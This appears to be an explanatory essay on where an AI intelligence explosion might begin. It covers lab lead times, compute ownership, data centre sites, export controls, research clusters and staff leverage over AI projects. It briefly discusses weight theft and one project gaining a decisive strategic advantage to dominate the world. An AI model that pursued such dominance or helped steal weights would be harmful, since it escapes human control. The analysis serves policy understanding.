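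A thief who copies the weights (the numbers that training produces) of the leading project's model has that model at once and can use it for research. The thief still needs enough chips to run it, and doesn't automatically learn how to train the next one. If the leader's models improve every month, a stolen copy is soon out of date unless the thief can improve it at a similar speed or steal again.

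### How leaders pull away

Secrecy about methods closes some of these routes, and holding back finished models hides part of the lead as well. Suppose the leader keeps each new model for three months before releasing it, while the follower releases its own immediately. If the public models are seven months apart, the companies are really ten months apart. In general:

real lag = public lag + leader's release delay − follower's release delay

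Interconnects estimates that Zhipu releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months, and considers it very likely that the two US companies have much better models in-house. Comparing released models would then understate the US lead over China by the difference in delay, and estimating that lead would depend as much on how long companies hold models back as on test scores.

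A leader with more chips can run more experiments and train larger models, and its government may be able to slow the followers. The US Department of Commerce has tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies from data centres elsewhere in Asia. Tom's Hardware cites a report that Zhipu postponed releases because it had lost access to advanced chips. DeepSeek is moving to chips from the Chinese company Huawei. This would make it less dependent on rented chips, but it means rewriting software built for Nvidia's chips.

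The leader can also use its best model for its own research. Followers do this too. According to The Decoder, Chinese developers, like OpenAI and Anthropic, report that their models already speed up their work. The leader's advantage from this depends on how much better its model is than the ones followers can use. That difference stays fairly small as long as followers can buy access to a recent model from the leader, but in an intelligence explosion it would grow as the leader pulled further ahead.

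An intelligence explosion would also make the slower ways of catching up less effective. Hiring a team and getting it to work, or repeating a result from hints, can easily take four months. At present the leader might improve by a few tens of per cent in that time, but with a doubling time of one month it would improve 16-fold. Stealing model weights may take no longer than before, so a leader in an explosion would have particular reason to fear theft.

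### Lags in earlier technology races

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered how long a leading project might stay ahead by comparing when different countries acquired strategic technologies such as nuclear weapons and satellite launchers. The Soviet Union tested a fission bomb in August 1949, four years and one month after the United States. It tested a bomb that used fusion in August 1953, nine months after the first American one, but did not test a true two-stage hydrogen bomb until 1955. The Soviet Union was first in space, launching Sputnik just under four months before the first American satellite.

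China's present lag in AI falls towards the short end of this range. The comparison is loose because a first test is a single event and doesn't mean the follower has caught up. The first American satellite, for example, weighed about 14 kilograms, while Sputnik weighed more than 80.

Soviet spies had obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb by 1945, and the first Soviet bomb was largely a copy of it. The Soviet Union still needed four years, and spent much of that time building the reactors and plants that produced the plutonium. Anyone who stole a model's weights but lacked the chips to run it would be in a similar position.

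The gap between two projects can shrink or reverse. France tested its first fission bomb in 1960, and China tested one about four and a half years later, in 1964. But China tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967, a year before France, so a forecast that assumed a constant lag would have been wrong within three years.

Bostrom used the typical lag between a leading project and its closest rival to judge whether one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate the world if it chose to. If the rise from roughly human ability to superintelligence takes days or weeks, the leader will probably finish before anyone else starts. If it takes many years, several projects will probably go through it together. With a lag of six to eight months, the outcome is uncertain if the rise takes between a few months and a couple of years.

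### A race with a single prize

How long a project stays ahead depends on how many rivals it has as well as how far behind they are, because with more rivals it is more likely that at least one catches up. Economists can study this with an all-pay contest, in which every competitor pays for its own research and only the winner gets the prize.

Suppose two teams are racing to build the first AGI, and the prize is worth 1. If team i invests x_i and its rival invests x_j, team i wins with probability

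a_i · x_i / (b_i + x_i + x_j)

Here a_i is the team's highest possible chance of success, and b_i measures how hard the research is for that team. Each unit of investment costs c_i. Each team wants the best chance of winning that it can get without expecting to lose money, so its chance of winning has to be at least c_i · x_i. Dividing both by x_i and rearranging gives

x_i + x_j ≤ a_i / c_i − b_i

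The right-hand side is the highest combined investment by both teams at which team i can still break even. If this limit is 8 for the first team and 6 for the second, the first team invests 8 and the second stays out, because it would lose money on any investment. Likewise, with more teams, only the team with the highest limit takes part, unless several tie for the highest.

This depends on the leader caring about victory rather than profit. In the example, both teams have a = 0.5 and b = 2, with unit costs of 0.05 for the first and 0.0625 for the second. If the first team maximises its profit instead, it invests 1.6 and the second invests 4.4. The second then has a 27.5% chance of winning and the first has 10%, even though the first has lower costs.

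The AI companies of 2026 don't fit the strict version of the contest, which leaves one competitor unless there is an exact tie. At least four American companies are close to the frontier, and several Chinese ones follow. The contest's most doubtful assumption is that there is only one prize. Companies earn money from models that were never the best in the world, and The Decoder suggests that some customers may prefer a cheap model that is good enough. Adding a second prize raises each team's limit, so the teams can justify spending more, but the team with the highest limit still keeps the others out.

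The contest also assumes that each competitor knows the others' limits. Real companies don't, and when the lead changes every few weeks, each can reasonably believe that it has the best chance. Meta can also pay for AI with its advertising revenue, and a state can pay for a project that will never make a profit. Still, it seems right that high costs leave few competitors, given what a single large training run costs.

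The assumption of a single prize would be more realistic if companies expected an intelligence explosion to put one of them permanently ahead. Companies with lower spending limits might then give up or merge with a stronger rival, while a government that feared the winner could keep its own project going at a loss.

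## Where the computing power stands and whether it must be in one place

Even a competitor willing to lose money needs chips. Nobody keeps a public register of them. Companies announce only some of their machines, and in 2022 Chinese owners stopped reporting to the Top500, the main international ranking of supercomputers.

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) tried to catalogue the world's AI supercomputers. They searched the web for phrases such as "GPU cluster", country by country and 12 days at a time, used a language model to extract names and chip counts, and checked the candidates by hand. They included a system only if it was on a single campus, contained chips suited to AI training and had at least 1% of the performance of the best system at the time. They found about 500 that started operating between 2019 and early 2025.

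By their count, the United States had about 75% of the total performance in March 2025 and China about 15%. Companies owned about 80%, up from less than 40% in 2019. The largest government machine they knew of, El Capitan at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory in California, had 22% of the performance of Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee.

The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity, so one newly discovered machine could shift these shares noticeably. Governments publish more about their systems than companies do, so the true private share is probably higher. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch AI's count of Chinese systems as a lower bound. The American lead over China also depends on how performance is measured, and is about fivefold for calculations with 16-bit numbers but about eightfold if each chip uses the least precise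 format it supports.

Pilz and colleagues also warn that a machine's location does not determine who owns or uses it. Colossus, for example, is in Tennessee and belongs to SpaceXAI (xAI's name since SpaceX bought it), but Epoch AI lists its user as Anthropic, a direct competitor of SpaceXAI.

### Owners, users and host countries

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the processing power of an Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022. According to its 2026 data, the world had about 20 million units at the end of 2025. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned 71% of them, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about 5 million, or a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any of those five American companies.

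OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear among the owners because they rent nearly all their computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 1.7 million units, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The order at the top is uncertain because the range for DeepMind is 1 million to 2.5 million. Together, the five used a little under a third of the world's AI compute.

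OpenAI divided its share of the world's AI compute about evenly between serving customers and research, including training, so its research ran on roughly 4% of the world's total. An intelligence explosion that started there would therefore have counted as local. OpenAI could have doubled its research share by turning its customers away. To get much more, it would have had to persuade Microsoft, Oracle or another compute provider to displace other customers. Google has more room to expand because it owns about three times as much compute as DeepMind uses, though search, advertising and cloud customers use the rest.

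China's share depends even more on what one counts. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs and production data to estimate where AI chips have ended up since 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to count everything Chinese users can reach, including smuggled chips and chips they rent abroad. It estimates a total of 2.8 million units, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

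| Estimate | What it counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues, March 2025 | Large systems, by location | 75% | 15% |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Chips since 2022, by the country they ended up in | 72% | About 10% |
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | Chips by owner, without smuggled or rented ones | 71% for the five largest companies | Just over 5% |
| ChinaTalk | Chips that Chinese users can reach | No estimate | About an eighth |

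The estimates of China's share are easier to reconcile than they look, because the right count depends on the question. The chips inside China are the starting point for estimating what Beijing could seize. An estimate of what a Chinese project could train should also include the chips it rents abroad, as long as it can keep renting them.

### The largest sites

None of the five largest sites in Epoch AI's data at the end of November 2026 is in California. The distances below are rough and measured in a straight line from Silicon Valley.

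| Site | Owner of the chips | Power for computing | Compute in H100-equivalents | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1,800 miles |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1,900 miles |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,300 miles |
| Prometheus, New Albany, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 | 2,100 miles |
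| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 | 2,100 miles |

Abilene has a fifth less power than New Carlisle but a quarter more compute, because the two sites use different chips. An observer who can see only the cooling equipment has to guess which chips a site uses before estimating its compute. Epoch AI's power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, according to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

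The location of these sites depends mostly on power. Each one adds as much demand to the local grid as a large city; San Diego, for comparison, draws about 800 megawatts on average. Industrial electricity costs about three times as much in California as in Texas, which has 15 of the 99 sites that Epoch AI covers, more than any other state. Many new sites in the Midwest and South are close to large power lines and fibre networks, with room for several huge buildings. Permits also matter. SpaceXAI gets some of the power for Colossus 2 from gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi, so it needed approval from regulators there too. Epoch AI found that developers need between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt.

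Single sites have grown faster than Pilz and colleagues expected. They projected that the leading system would reach 600 megawatts in June 2026 and a gigawatt a year later, but Colossus 2 has already passed a gigawatt. Epoch AI estimates in *AI data centers* that the largest site's computing capacity doubles every seven months. It also finds that the capacity of newly sold chips doubles every nine months, so computing power at the top of the industry doesn't seem to be spreading across more sites so far.

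Known building plans suggest that this may change. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,260 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. The record for power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and at that rate it would pass 4,000 megawatts by then. A company could still build a bigger site in time, but few places can supply that much electricity. Pilz and colleagues calculated that the leading system would need 9,000 megawatts by 2030, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce, and concluded that companies would probably have to spread their training runs over several sites.

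### Why training has favoured one site

In a large training run, many groups of chips hold identical copies of the model. Each group reads different examples and calculates how each of the model's weights, or parameters, should change. The groups then average their results and all make the same change. No group can start the next step until the slowest has finished, so expensive chips sit idle while data is being sent, unless programmers arrange for them to keep calculating during the transfer.

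Suppose a model has one trillion parameters and the update for each takes 2 bytes. One exchange then moves

10¹² × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes = 16 terabits

Sending 16 terabits between two sites after each training step takes 1.6 seconds over a link that carries 10 terabits a second. If the computing in each step takes ten seconds, the transfer makes each step 16% longer, which a company might accept. A good home connection, which carries one gigabit a second, would take 16,000 seconds, or nearly four and a half hours, after every ten seconds of computing.

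The sites can cut this traffic by exchanging results less often. If each site trains its own copy for, say, 500 steps before the sites average the results, average traffic falls 500-fold, from 1.6 terabits a second to 3.2 gigabits a second in the example. Researchers at Google DeepMind published one such method, DiLoCo, in 2023. In their tests with small models, eight groups that exchanged results every 500 steps learned about as well as groups that did so at every step. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, so a project may have to use more compute to get an equally good model.

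Each exchange is still as large as before and would take four and a half hours over the home connection after every 83 minutes of computing, so volunteers also have to compress what they send. If they can shrink it a hundredfold without losing much, the wait falls to under three minutes.

A project can hardly spread the second kind of traffic across sites at all. A trillion-parameter model is too large for one chip, so a group of chips divides each copy and exchanges intermediate results within every layer. With 100 layers and four exchanges in each, one step needs 400 exchanges. Light takes about 5.5 milliseconds to travel 1,100 kilometres through a fibre. If a project split one copy between sites that far apart, travel time alone would add more than two seconds to each step, however good the cable. Companies therefore keep each copy of the model on one site and send only the updates between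 sites.

### How far training across several sites has got

Large companies already train single models across several sites over their own fibre. Pilz and colleagues note that Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.0, from 2023, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, from 2025, were both reportedly trained across several supercomputers. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had linked its Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin, nearly 700 miles apart, so they could work on the same training run. In each case, one company was in charge and controlled the network.

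Companies have had less need to spread training across several sites than the size of their models might suggest. Pilz and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2025 the largest company-owned systems had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs required. Abilene may also have more computing power than the largest runs need today. If each of the 100,000 chips that trained GPT-6 Astra equals about 2.5 H100s, as Nvidia's published speeds imply, the run used about a quarter of the computing power now there.

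Training over the open internet is at a much earlier stage. In November 2024 Prime Intellect, a San Francisco company, released INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model trained on machines on three continents. In May 2025 it released INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model made by applying reinforcement learning to an existing model. Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines because participants can generate attempts at problems on their own and send in only the results. In March 2026 the Covenant-72B project reported that participants who joined over the internet had trained a 72-billion-parameter model from scratch on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or parts of words).

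Covenant-72B is large for a volunteer effort but tiny beside a leading company's model. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of calculations in a training run as 6 × parameters × tokens, which gives about 5 × 10²³ for Covenant-72B. H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would need about 330,000 chip-hours, which would cost $0.7 million to $1 million at $2 to $3 an hour. By the same method, INTELLECT-1 would have cost around $100,000. Astra's run took at least 216 million chip-hours on faster chips, so it was more than 650 times as large as Covenant-72B's. Infobae estimates that it cost at least $500 million.

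Better methods alone won't close that gap, because the five largest American owners hold most of the chips and have no reason to lend them to a volunteer project. Prime Intellect trained its next model, the 106-billion-parameter INTELLECT-3, on a single cluster of 512 chips. Training in one place is still easier when a project can get enough chips there.

China may have more reason to link distant sites, because it has fewer large ones. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* describes a network that connects 40 cities and supposedly achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. Introl sells data-centre services and gives no independent test of this figure. The efficiency would also depend greatly on the task, including whether the sites exchange updates every step or every 500 steps.

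### Running AI researchers needs less contact

Once a project has trained an AI researcher, it can run copies of it wherever it has chips. Each site needs the 2 terabytes of parameters only once, and sending them takes 1.6 seconds over the 10-terabit link or several hours over a home connection. After that, the copies mostly exchange text, code and results.

Suppose each copy writes 100 tokens a second, at about 4 bytes a token. A million copies would produce 400 megabytes of text a second, or 3.2 gigabits. The sites in the earlier example exchange data at the same average rate when they share updates every 500 steps. This is a negligible load for a company's own fibre, so a copy in Ohio could read what a copy in Texas had written a moment earlier.

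The copies' experiments are harder to spread across sites, because each one may be a small training run with the same heavy data traffic as a large one. But a small run fits on one site, so thousands of them can run in different places without exchanging data. Only a test at the full size of the next model needs the largest site or several linked ones.

A leading project could therefore run its automated researchers in a dozen states and still train their successors mainly in one. The scattered copies, like Drexler's services, could all have a single owner. Each additional site also adds a place where someone could steal the model's weights, so a secretive project might use fewer sites than its network would allow.

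### The supply chain in Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea

The chips in all these places come from far fewer factories, above all TSMC's in Taiwan. TSMC needs lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the kind that prints the finest patterns, using extreme ultraviolet light. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of it, and the American company Micron makes much of the rest.

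The next step is advanced packaging, another TSMC speciality, which mounts the processor and memory side by side on a piece of silicon with thousands of tiny connections. TSMC began making processors for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Arizona in October 2025, but at that time it still had to package them in Taiwan. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a supply chain under growing strain and tracks advanced processors, memory and packaging.

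A war over Taiwan would hurt every project, though not equally. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States.

Chips that companies have already installed would keep running, however. If a project's compute normally grows 2.5-fold a year and deliveries stop for a year, the project ends the year with the same compute it started with, or 40% of what it had planned. That would badly delay a project that needs ever larger training runs to automate research, but it might do little to one that has already automated research and can improve its software on fixed hardware. The influence of Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea is therefore greatest in the years before an intelligence explosion. How much they keep once it starts depends on whether experiments run short of chips.

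### What export controls have done to China's supply

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia responded with weaker chips designed to stay within the rules. When Washington tightened the rules on one of these chips, the H20, in 2025, official exports paused and Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of new AI compute in China.

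Huawei is a poor replacement for Nvidia. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much slower, so its output would come to about 880,000 H100-equivalents against Nvidia's 23 million, or less than 4%. The controls on lithography keep SMIC, Huawei's Chinese manufacturer, from packing circuits as densely as TSMC does, but memory is currently the tighter limit. Huawei's best chip of 2025 used Samsung or SK Hynix memory and TSMC processors, much of it from stockpiles that Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026. If Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

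The effect is visible at Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), it has 81,000 H100-equivalents of compute and 170 megawatts of power. Colossus 2 has seven times the power but 18 times the compute. China can make up for some of this by building more power plants and connecting more chips. Huawei already links 384 chips into one fast system, while Nvidia's comparable rack links 72. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* discusses the Chinese company Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. If the claim is true, the controls limit how many such runs China can carry out but no longer prevent them.

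Smugglers also get chips into China despite the controls. Epoch AI estimates that they brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents up to the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country. One route may run through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

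Chinese companies can also use chips outside China. Two data centres in Epoch AI's list are in the Malaysian state of Johor and belong to DayOne, a Singapore company that split off from a Chinese operator. *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, an analysis by the investment firm Wing VC, reports that since 31 May 2026 Chinese-owned companies have needed an American licence to buy advanced chips, including through subsidiaries outside China. That would block new purchases but leave them the chips they already have.

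The controls have probably lowered China's share, though the American companies' enormous spending would have lowered it anyway. One policy change could reverse much of the effect. The Council on Foreign Relations has argued against selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips, which it says would provide more compute than China could make itself before 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same processing power as an H100 and more memory, so the sale would more than double the total compute that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese users can reach.

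Chinese models are closer to the frontier than China's share of chips would suggest. At the current growth rate of training compute, a country with a seventh of the American total might be expected to lag by about 16 months, at least twice the actual lag. Chinese companies may be putting a larger share of their compute into a few good models, and they can learn from what the leaders have already discovered. Neither advantage would help as much in an intelligence explosion. If compute determines how many AI researchers a country can run, a country with a seventh of the chips could run only about a seventh as many, unless its models need fewer chips to do the same work.

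### What the Gulf campuses change

In May 2025 OpenAI and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, announced Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt data centre on a campus that could eventually reach 5 gigawatts. The first stage is smaller than Colossus 2 is now. If fully built, the campus would be much larger than any American site on Epoch AI's list of plans, and the United Arab Emirates would become a major location for AI compute without having a leading AI company.

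American companies would supply the chips and do much of the work on them, under American export licences. The host government would control the land, the electricity and the police who could enter the building. Such a campus seems better suited to running copies of a model, which need little contact, than to joining a training run in Texas, which would mean sending updates across an ocean. But a company that ran its automated researchers there would have moved much of its research to another country, even if every employee stayed in San Francisco.

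These plans also depend on peace in the region. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, the sea passage out of the Gulf, could slow data-centre construction and interrupt Gulf investment in AI, though it probably wouldn't derail the worldwide build-up.

Pilz and colleagues think that the United States could cut off the supply of chips if a foreign campus threatened its lead. A host government that seized the campus would keep the chips already there. But the capacity of new chips is doubling every nine months, so the government's computing power would soon be small by comparison unless Washington agreed to sell it more chips.

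## Why AI researchers gather in a few cities

Most leading American AI companies keep their researchers in San Francisco, one of the most expensive places in the world to employ people, even though their chips can be in Texas or Abu Dhabi. This suggests that researchers gain something from working near one another.

Economists usually give three reasons, which go back to Alfred Marshall's 1890 writing on English industrial towns. The first is a shared labour market. Where a trade has many employers, a specialist can change jobs without moving house, and a company that needs ten people who have trained large models can find them. The second is that people share knowledge in person. A researcher who spends three months on a method that doesn't work will rarely publish the failure, but may mention it over dinner to a friend, who can then avoid the same method. The third is that clusters attract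 specialised suppliers, including venture capitalists, who buy shares in companies too young to borrow from a bank. These investors need to know the field to judge such companies, and can more easily advise those nearby.

Informal conversations leave no record, so Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson (1993), in *Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations*, looked for evidence of local knowledge sharing in patents, which cite the earlier patents they build on. To account for fields already being concentrated in certain places, they paired each citing patent with a control from the same technical class and about the same date that didn't cite the original. For original patents from 1980, the citing patents were two to six times as likely as the controls to come from the same metropolitan area, even excluding companies' citations of their own work. The effect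 faded slowly as the patents aged. When Peter Thompson and Melanie Fox-Kean repeated the comparison in 2005 with much narrower technical classes, most of the local effect disappeared, so some of the original controls were probably not similar enough to the citing patents.

The ten largest American computer science clusters contain 69% of the country's inventors in that field. In *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, Moretti (2021) found that inventors produced more and better patents in larger clusters. He followed 109,846 inventors and compared the same people before and after they moved, because good inventors might simply choose larger clusters. His central estimate implies that a cluster ten times as large makes an inventor about 17% more productive.

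People might also move just as their careers take off, so Moretti studied inventors who stayed in a shrinking cluster. In Rochester, New York, Kodak declined as digital photography replaced film. Inventors at other companies there became about a fifth less productive relative to inventors elsewhere.

These patents date from before video calls were common, and AI companies don't patent many of their best methods. This secrecy may make being nearby more valuable, since outsiders have little to read. Employees who change jobs spread some of what the companies don't publish, and California makes such moves easier by refusing to enforce most contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor.

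### The Bay Area's share of jobs and money

The San Francisco Bay Area had 98,699 workers with AI skills in June 2026, according to CBRE's *Bay Area's AI Job Growth Offsets Broader Tech Pullback* (2026). That was 13% of the total for the United States and Canada, ahead of New York with 9%. CBRE is a property company and benefits from good news about office markets, but Brookings' *Mapping the AI economy* (2025) also found 13% by counting American job advertisements. The region has only 2.7% of employment in American metropolitan areas, according to Dallas Innovates' *Dallas-Fort Worth Metro Named ‘AI Star Hub’ in Brookings Report*.

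The Bay Area's share is higher for research and companies. In 2021 Brookings credited the region with a quarter of American AI conference papers, patents and companies, according to Axios' *A massive regional gap is opening around AI* (2021).

Investment is even more concentrated, though estimates differ. CBRE's *Which markets have the most Tech Talent specializing in Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) puts the Bay Area's share of American venture capital for AI since 2020 at 80%. The investor blog SaaStr puts it at 51.5% for the year to June 2026, using data from Carta, which sells software for managing company shares. A few very large deals can change these totals substantially, so the gap may depend on which companies each count includes. *Is California a Harbinger of the AI Job Disruption?* (Fox, 2026) reports that California as a whole took 60% of all American venture capital in 2025 and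 85% in the first quarter of 2026.

The investment figures are probably more useful than the 13% for judging where an intelligence explosion might begin. The job counts include people who apply AI in banks and consulting firms, while much of the investment goes to the few companies that train the largest models. But those companies spend a lot of it on chips and electricity in other states.

### Where leading researchers train and work

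*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) uses samples of authors from NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. It uses the country of each author's first degree as a proxy for their country of origin.

| Authors at NeurIPS | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | Nearly half |
| Working at American institutions | 59% | 42% |
| Working at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% |

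By 2025, half of the researchers presenting there had begun their careers in China, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, which cites The Economist.

This shift doesn't come mainly from researchers leaving America. Sheehan and Zhuang traced the 100 people in the 2019 sample who had come from China and worked at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and only ten had gone to Chinese ones. But a few returnees can matter a great deal. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI.

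More of China's researchers now never leave the country. The Hoover Institution's *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (2026) examines the 356 people credited on DeepSeek's seven main papers. Of the 271 whose careers could be traced, 53.5% had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions. An American visa ban would have done little to stop them from building DeepSeek's models.

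Conference papers are a poor guide to which project leads, because the leading companies publish little. AI World concludes from the 2025 NeurIPS papers that Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco increasingly shape AI research. That list leaves out London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, and Hangzhou, where DeepSeek and Alibaba are based.

DeepMind is the strongest case against treating the Bay Area as the only candidate, since it used nearly as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025. If an intelligence explosion began at DeepMind, many of the staff would be in London and the owner in California. DeepSeek grew without Silicon Valley's finance because High-Flyer, a Hangzhou hedge fund, paid for it. In Beijing, Zhipu came out of research at Tsinghua University, where Yang had also studied. Mistral was started in Paris in 2023 by former employees of Google DeepMind and Meta, so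 laboratories that American companies opened in Europe helped to train their own competitors. The economics of clusters can explain these cities as well as it explains San Francisco, but it doesn't predict which of them will win.

### Silicon Valley's military customers

Silicon Valley owes much of its early growth to the American military. Frederick Terman, Stanford's dean of engineering, had run a secret wartime laboratory for jamming enemy radar, and he then brought military money for electronics research to the university. In 1956 Lockheed began moving its missile division to the area, where it developed the Polaris submarine missile and became the largest local employer. Fairchild Semiconductor, two of whose founders later started Intel, made its first sale in 1958, supplying 100 transistors at $150 each for the computer of a planned bomber. It later supplied transistors for the Minuteman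 nuclear missile.

In 1962 the American government bought practically all the integrated circuits that American companies made. By 1968 the military share had fallen to a little over a third, and the average price had dropped from about $50 to just over $2. Military buyers supported the industry while its products were too expensive for almost anyone else. The Pentagon's research agency also funded early AI research in the area, including Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute that could plan its own movements.

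"Silicon Valley" and "the military" partly overlap as answers, since a private company can depend on military orders. But the military can be a company's customer without directing its research. Robert Noyce, who ran Fairchild, was happy to sell to the armed forces but largely avoided their research contracts because he wanted the company to choose its own projects. HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* reports that Google announced a classified contract with the Pentagon in April 2026. Such a contract can likewise bring military work into a civilian laboratory without giving the Pentagon command of its research.

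### When machines do most of the research

People who expect the Singularity to begin in San Francisco often argue that the best researchers are there. This argument holds as long as people do the research, but copies of an AI that does research can work together from different sites.

Moretti's estimate gives a rough idea of how much the pull of a cluster might weaken as machines do more of the research. Suppose the contributions of people and machines simply add up, and a project moves its staff to a cluster ten times as large. If people do all the research, total output rises by 17%. If they do a tenth of it, output rises by only 1.7%. In the second case, doubling the machines would raise output by 90%, assuming the extra machines are as productive as the first ones, so a project in a remote town with twice the chips would produce much more research than one in San Francisco.

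The contributions may not simply add together, though. If every experiment still needs a person to choose it or check the result, more machines make those people scarcer and more valuable. Human review already limits how fast Anthropic can use Claude's code. San Francisco's pull could therefore grow stronger before it fades. The job figures fit this so far. As AI took over a growing share of the research, the Bay Area gained more than 20,000 AI jobs in the year to June 2026, according to CBRE.

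Automation would also make it harder for trailing companies to catch up by hiring the leader's researchers. A company that replaced most of its research staff with AI would have fewer people who could take its methods elsewhere, so its lead might last longer.

The people who remain would still matter for deciding what the machines work on. But if "here" means the place where most of the research happens, it would be wherever the chips are rather than the office in San Francisco, and whoever controlled the chips could move the work elsewhere.

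### What staff can still refuse to do

Employees have power over a project because they can refuse a task, resign or tell the public what they know. Its AI systems lack this kind of power, because a company that trains one to refuse certain tasks can train the next version to accept them.

In July 2026, staff of the leading companies warned in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that automated research could make AI advance faster than people can understand or control. They wrote that each company and country is under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the means to slow down if necessary, but did not ask for a pause.

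akrolsmir (2026), a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, copied the list of signatories when it had 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories and OpenAI 330, so two San Francisco companies accounted for about three-quarters. Google and Meta employed nearly all the others. Staff of the French company Mistral signed too, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms*. A letter like this can draw on the Bay Area's close network of researchers, but it has little hold over a project in Hangzhou.

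Senior leaders signed the letter too, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories disagreed with one another. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes a Google researcher, Danny Sawyer, who thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. None of the signatories promised to stop work if the government ignored the request.

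A threat to leave can be much more effective. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless he came back. He returned within days. The staff showed they could overrule the board, though they used this power to restore a leader, not to slow the company down.

A single resignation has less effect. Sofia Liguori, an engineer at DeepMind who had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, resigned in October 2026 over the company's military work. She had organised protests for a year and concluded that petitions weren't enough. "We should have gone on strike this year," she said, according to HR NEWS.

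Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues that a strike could work because skilled AI researchers are so scarce. If a dozen of the best threatened to walk out, their company would want to negotiate even if the law didn't require it. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic might agree to refuse the same dangerous project, which would ease the competitive pressure between the companies. Negotiations between unions also attract less scrutiny under competition law than agreements between companies.

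Speaking to outsiders is riskier. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026 after an investigation into leaks. The company says they broke its rules on sensitive information and denies punishing them for raising concerns. The researchers dispute this and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

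All these forms of pressure depend on the company needing its staff. Once AI can do their work, a strike would hurt the company less and a resignation might hardly slow it down. Employees who want to influence an intelligence explosion therefore have more power before it begins, and some think they should use it now. In November 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) relayed an Axios report, based on more than two dozen anonymous interviews, that employees at both companies worried their unreleased systems were becoming too powerful ever to release safely. Some wanted all training of new models to stop.

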